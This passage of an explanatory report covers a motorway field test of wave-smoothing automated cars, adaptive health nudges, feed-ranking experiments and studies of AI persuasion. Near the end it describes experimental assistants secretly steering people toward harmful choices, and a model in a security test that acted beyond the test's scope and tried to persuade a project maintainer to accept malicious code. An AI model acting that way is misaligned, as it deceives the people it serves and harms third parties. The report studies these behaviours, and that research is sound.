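For the test in November 2022, the consortium hired more than 150 drivers, including college students, security guards and relatives of team members. The cars began leaving at 6:00 each morning so that all would be on the road by 7:30. Each driver had an assigned route and lane and switched on the special cruise control there. The researchers used two overlapping routes instead of the single loop they had considered, because they expected the test cars on a single loop to cause a queue at one exit that could back up onto the motorway.

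The road had 276 cameras along about four miles, on poles more than 100 feet tall. Software used the video to track every passing vehicle, and energy models estimated fuel use from the tracks. This let the team study the other drivers as well as its own cars.

Lee and colleagues compare Wednesday 16 November, when the controllers were active 38% of the time, with Thursday 17 November, when they were active 78% of the time. They attribute the increase to drivers feeling more comfortable with the system and to more reliable communication. On Wednesday, a patch of high fuel use around 8:25 coincided with a group of test cars whose controllers were all off. Thursday had no such group and no patch of similar size. Earlier on Wednesday, a traffic wave weakened as it met two active cars, grew as four inactive ones drove through it, and weakened again among several active ones.

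These observations fit the theory, but they don't establish whether the cars saved fuel, or how much. Controlled vehicles were on the road both days, and demand may have differed between the two mornings. Drivers could also have been more likely to switch off the controller in bad stop-and-go traffic, in which case the wave would have caused the inactivity rather than resulted from it. Lee and colleagues say that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution", and call the episode with the wave an anecdote.

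Accounts of the test often put the energy savings near the controlled cars at 15% to 20%, but Lee and colleagues' results contain no such figure. Ji and colleagues, several of whom worked on the test, list a 12% to 16% reduction in carbon dioxide from the reinforcement-learning field data, but their table doesn't show which traffic served as the comparison. Savings near the controlled cars also can't be applied to the whole road, since most drivers were farther away. So far, the large whole-road savings come only from the simulations and the ring.

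The papers were published in a journal in February 2025. The abstract of *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the control system, and the abstract of the companion paper, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, covers planning, lessons learned and a simulation for evaluating the traffic. Neither abstract gives a measured saving.

### How much there is to save

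Ji and colleagues estimated how much pollution the waves cause. They reconstructed more than 500,000 car journeys from speeds the same cameras measured during nine weeks of morning traffic in 2024. For each journey, they computed a smoother one with the same start, end and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original or fall more than a set distance behind it. They then ran both journeys through the US Environmental Protection Agency's emission model.

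With a maximum extra gap of 0.1 mile (about 160 metres), carbon dioxide fell by 9.8% to 14.1% depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29% to 36%. A gap of 32 metres achieved much of the benefit, cutting carbon dioxide by 6% to 11%. Heavy trucks could save two to three times as much as cars, about 26% to 32%. The potential was smallest in the worst traffic. It was only 2.5% on a day when an incident closed several lanes, because no reasonable gap can absorb a long standstill.

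The smoothing is applied after the journey, using knowledge of the whole trip that no car has while driving. But Ji and colleagues call the estimate conservative because it smooths one car at a time and leaves out any benefit to the drivers behind. The estimate roughly indicates what a car could save by driving smoothly itself, but it doesn't measure the further saving from changing how other people drive.

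### Cut-ins and tailgaters

The gap that absorbs a traffic wave looks like free space to a driver in the next lane. At 10 m/s, drivers in the CIRCLES simulator need about 19 metres of road each, including a 5-metre car length, so a 160-metre gap has room for about eight of them. Each car that moves in shortens the gap and may force the controlled vehicle to brake, which starts a new disturbance. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field experiments, some drivers cut in and impatient drivers behind tailgated. Tailgating also works against the smoothing, because a driver who follows closely has to brake harder.

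The team prepared for cut-ins in two ways. Lee and colleagues describe a mechanism, for the few cars with direct control of acceleration, that detects a car moving in and softens the braking if there is enough room. In one recorded case, a car cut in 65 metres ahead and the mechanism smoothed the response for 2.9 seconds. On the other cars, the ordinary cruise control handled cut-ins. Lichtlé and colleagues also built a model from Interstate 24 data in which the chance of a cut-in depends on the gap size and traffic speed. With this model switched on, the controlled vehicles still smoothed the waves, but less well. But more vehicles got through, because the cars that cut in used road that would otherwise have stayed empty.

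The researchers used the cut-in model only for evaluation, so the controller never learned to keep a gap that other drivers wouldn't cut into. The simulations also leave out resentment, so a simulated driver keeps the same preferred distance no matter how long the car ahead has been driving slowly.

Real commuters might also learn to get around the cars. In the driving simulators of the previous section, people learned within a few dozen encounters to get around a car that held them back. The CIRCLES test lasted a week, so a regular commuter met the cars on a few mornings at most. If the cars were permanent, some drivers might learn to spot them and use the gaps. These drivers would have less reason to resist than the people in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments, who lost points whenever the car slowed them, because average speed in the simulated waves fell by only about 2%. They might still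 resist, though, because they would see the gap but not the jam it helped prevent.

### Who pays and who gains

The driver of a controlled vehicle mainly loses time and has the annoyance of watching other cars cut in. At 10 m/s, each car that cuts in causes a delay of about two seconds if the controlled vehicle then restores its gap, so eight cause a delay of about 16 seconds. On the first of the two days compared, the controllers were off most of the time, partly because drivers weren't yet comfortable with them. After feedback from its drivers, the team limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's current speed. Drivers behind the controlled vehicles had no such way to get the system changed.

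The controlled vehicle's fuel economy improved more than the average car's with the third and fourth versions of the controller, so its owner wouldn't be making a sacrifice. The drivers behind are free riders, since they benefit from equipment they haven't paid for, but they take nothing away from the owner. Drivers who cut in, however, use up the buffer that everyone behind depends on.

A bigger problem is that a manufacturer might tune its cruise control to cut the buyer's fuel bill, because a buyer can see the fuel economy of their own car but not that of the 24 cars behind it. Such a system could fail to save fuel for the traffic, as happened with the second version of the controller, when some of the simulated cars saved fuel only for themselves. Trucks may be the best place to start, as Ji and colleagues suggest, because they have the most fuel to save and usually have trained drivers.

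### Speed limits that change with the traffic

Variable speed limits serve the same goal through road signs. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes learned controllers that set the limits shown along Interstate 24. "Multi-agent" means that several controllers act on the same traffic, each making its own decisions. Like the Speed Planner, such a system slows drivers before they reach a jam. The CIRCLES researchers describe their planner as a variable speed limit that moves with the cars.

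Every driver can read the speed on a road sign, knows that a road authority posted it, and can ignore it at the risk of a fine. A driver behind a controlled vehicle gets no request to refuse and has much less choice about speed. Whether that driver could ever consent is a separate question.

Signs and controlled vehicles differ less once some drivers obey the signs. A driver who slows down for a sign holds up the cars behind, much as a controlled vehicle does, and the share of drivers who comply plays the same role as the share of controlled vehicles. Obedient drivers also open gaps that drivers who ignore the sign can fill. Free riding therefore continues with signs, and the burden falls on everyone who obeys them instead of a small fleet that signed up for it.

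Shen and colleagues simulated a ring road on which a traffic authority sets the preferred speed of one or more connected cars according to traffic density, balancing the number of vehicles that get through against the size of the traffic waves. Both improved substantially in the simulations. They suggest the authority could also send the speed to human drivers as advice. Drivers would know they were being advised, as they do with a road sign, and the advice could reach them between signs. Its effect would depend entirely on whether they followed advice that mostly benefits the cars behind them.

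## Steering by ranking, defaults and timed prompts

Feeds and apps influence people by changing which options they notice first and which take the least effort. They work this way because people can scroll past a post or ignore a notification, unlike a driver stuck behind a controlled vehicle, who has to slow down when it does.

The order of posts in a feed can affect how users respond to them, even when nobody has tailored it. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic posts on the social network Bluesky that shows the newest posts first. Users were four times as likely to "like" a post that appeared first in their feed as one that never got higher than fifth. Position probably explains much of this gap, because the feed doesn't sort posts by predicted appeal, but posts in first place are also newer, which could explain some of it.

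A default influences people who never change the setting. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users switch between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that 76% of the users they recruited had the algorithmic feed. Some of them presumably preferred it, so the default accounts for only part of that figure. The effort a choice takes matters offline too. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

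An operator who sends a prompt also chooses when it arrives. Qian, Walton and colleagues, in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, distinguish "push" features, such as notifications, from "pull" features that people have to open themselves. A notification can reach someone who has forgotten the app exists, but it also interrupts them. People who get too many may abandon the app or habituate, responding less and less until they stop noticing the notifications.

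### An adaptive nudge, step by step

An adaptive nudge changes with a person's situation and past responses. Take an app like HeartSteps, which US researchers built to get inactive adults walking. A fully adaptive version would go through five steps:

1. Observe the context. At set times called decision points, the app collects data such as location, weather and whether the person is already moving.
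2. Predict receptiveness. A response model estimates how much difference a prompt would make at that moment.
3. Choose a prompt. A decision rule selects one of several messages, or none. If the person is driving, it always selects none.
4. Measure the response. The app records a proximal outcome, such as the number of steps in the next half hour, which stands in for the distal outcome, long-term physical activity.
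5. Update. The system revises its estimates, so the next prompt may come at a different time or with different wording.

Designers can easily make an app predict the total steps after a prompt instead of the steps the prompt adds. Suppose someone takes 300 steps in half an hour at lunchtime without a prompt and 360 with one. In the late afternoon, they take 100 without a prompt and 180 with one. An app that sends prompts when it predicts the most steps will choose lunchtime and get credit for walks the person would have taken anyway. The afternoon prompt adds more, 80 steps instead of 60. If the designers subtract 70 steps for each interruption, only the afternoon prompt is worth sending. If each prompt also makes the next one 10% less effective, the afternoon gain drops to about 65 steps after two prompts, which is below 70, so the app should stop prompting for a while. The app can learn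 these differences only if it sometimes sends nothing when it could have sent a prompt.

In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2017) named the nudges that a system keeps re-personalising in this way. A canteen that puts salad in front of the lasagne nudges every customer identically, every day. A hypernudge is more like a changing arrangement of many nudges, different for each person and revised as that person responds. *Hypernudge* treats this as a form of regulation by design, in which the operator uses correlations that nobody could see without the data to steer people's attention and decisions. Yeung considers such nudges far more powerful than fixed ones. That is plausible, since a person who has learned to walk past the salad may face a different arrangement the next day, but only experiments can test how much more powerful they are.

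### What HeartSteps did to walking

In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 adults used the app for six weeks. Up to five times a day, at times each person had picked, the app chose at random whether to suggest a walk, suggest a break from sitting, or send nothing. It also sent nothing if its sensors showed that the person was already walking. Each person could be randomized up to 210 times over the 42 days.

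An ordinary trial assigns each person once, to the app or to a control group, and shows whether the app as a whole works. A micro-randomised trial randomly decides, many times for each person, whether to send a prompt. It compares moments when people got a prompt with moments when they could have got one but didn't, so it can show when a prompt works and whether its effect changes over time.

Participants took 253 steps on average in the half hour after a decision point with no suggestion. The suggestions added these:

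| Suggestion | Extra steps at the start | Extra steps, six-week average |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 167 (66%) | 35 (14%) |
| Walking | 271 (107%) | 59 (24%) |
| Break from sitting | not reported separately | no detectable effect |

Assuming a pace of about 100 steps a minute, a suggestion of any kind added more than a minute and a half of walking at first, but only about 20 seconds (35 steps) on average over the whole trial. That average was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), while the average for walking suggestions was significant.

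The trial is good evidence that prompts changed behaviour in the following half hour, but much weaker evidence that people walked more overall, because a walk at noon may replace one at two o'clock. Everyone had the app, so the trial can't show how they would have behaved without it. The random timing may also have made the effect fade faster, because some prompts arrived when a trained decision rule would have sent nothing. Some people barely took part. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reused data from 37 participants, excluded ten who had never interacted with the app.

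In the driving experiments, people learned to get around a car that was holding them back. The HeartSteps participants had volunteered for an app meant to help them walk more and had no obvious reason to resist it, yet its influence faded too. They may have got used to the notifications, so fading influence doesn't show that people object to it.

*Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* found a similar pattern in a micro-randomised trial with 93 participants from a student population. The messages may have increased steps, but less so as time went on. In a longer follow-up trial, HeartSteps II, the app keeps randomising its suggestions for a year, according to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. One analysis of that trial, *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, used only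 ten participants, partly because it needed people with fairly complete data. That is reasonable for building a detailed response model, but it tends to exclude people who stop wearing the tracker or answering the surveys, and they are the people most relevant to studying how the effect fades.

### How large are nudge effects?

Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 440 effect sizes from over 200 studies of nudges and found an average difference of 0.43 standard deviations between nudged and control groups (d = 0.43). With an effect of that size, the average nudged person would score higher than about two-thirds of the control group. Mertens and colleagues concluded that nudging was effective and widely applicable.

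Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Journals tend to favour positive results, so a study that finds nothing may never reach a meta-analysis. The reanalysis averaged over many statistical models, which differed in whether they included a real effect and whether they allowed for missing studies. After this correction, no evidence remained that nudges work.

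That result falls short of showing that nudges don't work. The correction for publication bias also depends on assumptions about which studies are missing, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that false assumptions produce false estimates. The paper adds that nudge studies differ so much in methods and participants that an average is hard to interpret. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) conclude in the title of their reply to Mertens that there is *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. This seems the safer conclusion, because it leaves room for some nudges to work well.

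*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids the problem of missing studies by including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised take-up, the share of people who did what it encouraged, by 1.4 percentage points, or 8%. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or 33%.

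Journals could arrive at such a large number by publishing mainly statistically significant results. If a trial has 200 people in each group and 26% of the control group take up the offer, the groups must differ by about 8.6 points for the result to be significant. Small trials selected this way would show large effects in print even when the true effect is one or two points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

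The lower figure is more credible, but it depends on the nudge units having kept a full record. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* notes that DellaVigna and Linos assumed this because they had access to the units' comprehensive records, and that they also tested the results for signs of selective reporting. An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having, since a letter to a million people would get 14,000 more of them to act, at little cost. But an effect that small is a poor basis for predicting what any one person will do.

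Later work has examined why some nudges work better than others. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, reports that nudges work better when people already want the favoured option, whether they decide quickly or deliberately. It also reports that nudges work about as well when people are told about them. If these findings are right, nudges mostly help people act on wishes they already have, and an operator loses little by disclosing the nudges. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines the roles of people's existing motivation and of substitution, where the nudged action replaces something else they would have done. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, on health messages that tell people what others do, found too many positive results among its least precise studies, which is the pattern publication bias would produce.

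These averages don't separate out hypernudges, which keep adapting to each person, so we can't tell from them how powerful hypernudges are. Social media feeds are the closest thing to a hypernudge that researchers have tested on thousands of people.

### What people click and what they say they want

A feed ranked by engagement starts with the posts a user is most likely to share, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether these are also the posts people say they want. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the top ten tweets in the platform's engagement-based timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet.

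The tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more partisan hostility (by 0.24) than the recent ones. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Overall, users wanted to see these tweets slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06), but they wanted the political ones less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based timeline made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore increased use even though, at least for politics, it showed people tweets they said they wanted less.

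Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline of the tweets that each person most wanted. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, most of this problem went away. The study measured reactions right after reading, so it doesn't show whether any of these timelines would have a lasting effect on political attitudes.

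People may also need help saying what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described the feed they wanted in an interview, and then approved of 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, compared with 50% in a baseline feed. Feeds that participants specified by hand, without an interview, did no better than the baseline. These results are again based on ratings, and people don't always keep using the feed they rate highest.

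### Changing feelings about the other party

Affective polarisation is hostility towards people who support the other political party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feeds affect it, using a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four.

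The experiment took place during the 2024 US election campaign, with 1,256 participants. After three days with their normal feeds, one group spent a week seeing 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the first group was then 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group, and the second was 2.5 degrees colder. These estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

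*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of similar size in a longer experiment. It tested five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months. One method moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a second also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that should appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth added posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 sources across the political spectrum.

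Averaged over all five methods, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side. Only the method that also pushed down outrage and the one that added news had significant effects individually. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and even the added news didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news.

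Both teams compare their results to the rise in polarisation over two and a half to three years, which makes a change of about two degrees out of 100 sound larger than it is. But Stray and colleagues could alter only desktop feeds, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that made the same change everywhere might have a larger effect.

### Changing what people do

Neither experiment changed behaviour much. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant difference in time spent on X, posts shared or posts liked. Stray and colleagues found that people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. So a platform may be able to make its feed less divisive without losing much business. Across the five methods, participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social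 media, mainly because of the groups that got added news or posts challenging stereotypes, so the extra time on X is weak evidence that people liked what they saw.

Gauthier and colleagues found larger effects on behaviour when they tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more than those who stayed. They also became more conservative on some questions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party didn't change, so the researchers would have missed the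 algorithm's political effect if they had measured only polarisation.

People who switched the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, showed no significant change in political opinions. The algorithm had shown users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts, which then also appeared in their chronological feeds. This probably explains why their opinions didn't change. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who choose the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, and that the shift in opinion seems to come from Republicans and independents.

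Each HeartSteps suggestion has to get a person's attention again, but following an account takes one tap and changes what they see for months. This lasting effect makes experiments on feeds harder to interpret. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram switched the algorithm off and found no effect on political attitudes, but that result would also be expected if the algorithm had already shaped whom people follow.

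## Assistants that persuade in conversation

A feed can only choose among posts that already exist, but a chatbot can write a new reply to whatever a person says. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model and others have a conversation with the model. The conversation changed opinions more than the message did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

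Three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK tested how well 19 models could change people's opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the last experiment, four commercial models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points.

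### Facts, personal data and model size

The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which restates a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on personal stories and sympathetic listening.

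Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation between the number of claims a strategy produced and its effect on opinions averaged 0.76. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99, but later experiments comparing models with human persuaders found the same pattern.

Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received nine facts such as age and party. On average this moved opinions by a further 0.4 points, and no method of personalising added more than one point. This result gives little support to Yeung's argument that personalised nudges are far more powerful than fixed ones. But the experiment measured only what a profile adds to a conversation, which is already partly personalised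 because the model answers what the person has just said.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training can matter more, as two releases of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a response model that predicted how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. The self-driving cars in earlier sections choose a manoeuvre in much the same way.

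Selecting replies this way added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models, whose weights anyone can download. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a small group could do this without help from a large company. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect, and selecting replies improved commercial models by only 0.6 points.

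The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An operator that trains an assistant only to change opinions may therefore get a less truthful assistant.

### Arguing with conspiracy theories

An assistant can be both persuasive and accurate. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked whether people keep believing conspiracy theories because the counterarguments they hear are too weak or too general. An influential alternative explanation is that these beliefs meet psychological needs, so evidence has little effect on them.

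According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory told GPT-4 Turbo about it and the evidence that convinced them, and the model rebutted that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true and the rest as misleading. Costello and colleagues also found that belief fell among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and that belief in conspiracy theories the conversation hadn't covered fell somewhat.

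*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern about it. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the manuscript and the published analysis applied the screening criteria for participants inconsistently, and problems with the public dataset made some reported numbers hard to reproduce. The researchers have since posted a data archive for a correction, and its summary still puts the reduction at about 20%. The exact figure deserves some caution until other teams reproduce it.

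Most of the follow-up work, including the three papers cited here, shares authors with the original study, so it isn't independent replication. *Human-AI dialogue research* (Rand, Pennycook and Costello) lists a study in which conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) and *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues), which deals with false beliefs about stolen elections, extend the method to new subjects.

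*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a 2026 experiment in which language models used the same technique to convince people of conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation leaves someone better informed therefore depends on what the operator tells the model to argue and how accurately it argues.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign or charity usually wants people to do something, such as vote or donate. In the petition experiments described in the first section, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. The petitions covered causes from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs, and the models had instructions to get a signature without revealing that they were trying to persuade. The models raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026.

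In the first experiment, participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot also gave about 8 pence more of their cash bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organisation when they could move it to another charity. They worked slightly harder at a dull clicking task that raised money, but this effect was no longer significant when the analysis left out the petition on child poverty.

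The second experiment compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the chatbot tries to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any of the other seven as it sees fit | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
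| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they didn't act | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and evidence for the cause | 16.2 |

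All eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies had no significant effect.

The experiments found no clear link between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and neither was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because the correlations are based on only eight and 15 conditions. With eight strategies, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

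Other evidence supports this. In both experiments, opinions changed more in the conditions where people said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning didn't predict signing. Opinions also changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A supporter has little room to become more supportive but may never have got round to signing anything, so a chatbot that helps with that step can collect a signature without changing the person's mind.

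This matters for any assistant whose operator judges it by what people do. The combined strategy produced about 237 extra signatures per thousand conversations, compared with about 162 for facts about the issue. A campaign that counts signatures has a reason to add pledges and appeals to regret and to look for people who already agree with it, while one that tracks opinions has a reason to pack each conversation with claims and talk to the unconvinced. A regulator that tested both campaigns' assistants with opinion surveys would probably underestimate the influence of the one used to collect signatures.

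### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI models competed with increasingly skilled people. The first three measured opinions on British policy questions. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
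|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the debaters many advantages. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, they used about 50% more claims, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

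The researchers also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. At the earlier rate of 0.3 points per claim, the effect would have fallen by 7.5 points, so each further claim probably adds less than the one before.

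The tie suggests that the AI won by saying more rather than by arguing better. But the researchers limited speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of making more claims from the other effects of long, instant replies. For example, people might have had less time to think of objections. The rules also barred the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a campaign worker could do in practice.

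Participants were poor at telling good information from bad. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the other party had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. An assistant's operator therefore can't count on users to notice false claims or to be less persuaded by them.

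The fourth experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, one of the strategies from the petition experiments.

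These canvassers had to type, without the voice and physical presence that may help them in person. The researchers didn't slow the AI down in this experiment, so its tie with the debaters applies only to changing opinions. A £1 bonus that someone has just received is also easier to give away than a monthly payment from their own bank account.

### Assistants with hidden goals

People who ask an assistant for advice usually can't see its instructions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive purchase or a habit of blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One version of the assistant worked for the user, a second secretly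 promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same but was also given a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial cases, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either of the manipulative assistants. With the neutral assistant, they did so 28% of the time according to the paper's results, or 36% according to its abstract. In the emotional cases, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one.

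The list of tactics made little difference to people's choices, but it may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial cases, 29% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant didn't. Because a hidden goal was enough to worsen people's choices, counting an assistant's manipulative tactics (its propensity) wouldn't show how much it changes decisions (its efficacy). Google DeepMind's manipulation study also measures the two separately. Most people still found both manipulative assistants helpful, but they couldn't lose money or a friend in these scenarios, so they had little reason to check the advice.

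In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or drop an advisory programme.

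*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the specialists made that had no single right answer. Two were whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which side the AI agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side, but was told to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

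On the four analytical choices, the specialists took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that those who had already taken the opposite side switched 60% of the time. The agent's stance on the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect on what the specialists recommended. But the coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier choices.

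When the specialists explained their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An operator who asked the specialists how much the agent had influenced them would have got a misleading answer.

The trial has limits. Both sides of each choice were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and some specialists may have seen no reason to argue. Wright points out that they knew statistics but not farming. The trial also had no human adviser for comparison, so it isn't clear that a confident colleague would have had less influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 had started.

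In all these experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that used persuasion only as a means to another end, during a cybersecurity challenge. The institute, a UK government body, gave the model the challenge in the summer of 2026. The model took actions outside the scope of the test, including trying to persuade a bystander, the human maintainer of an open-source project, to accept malicious code.

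### Captive audiences

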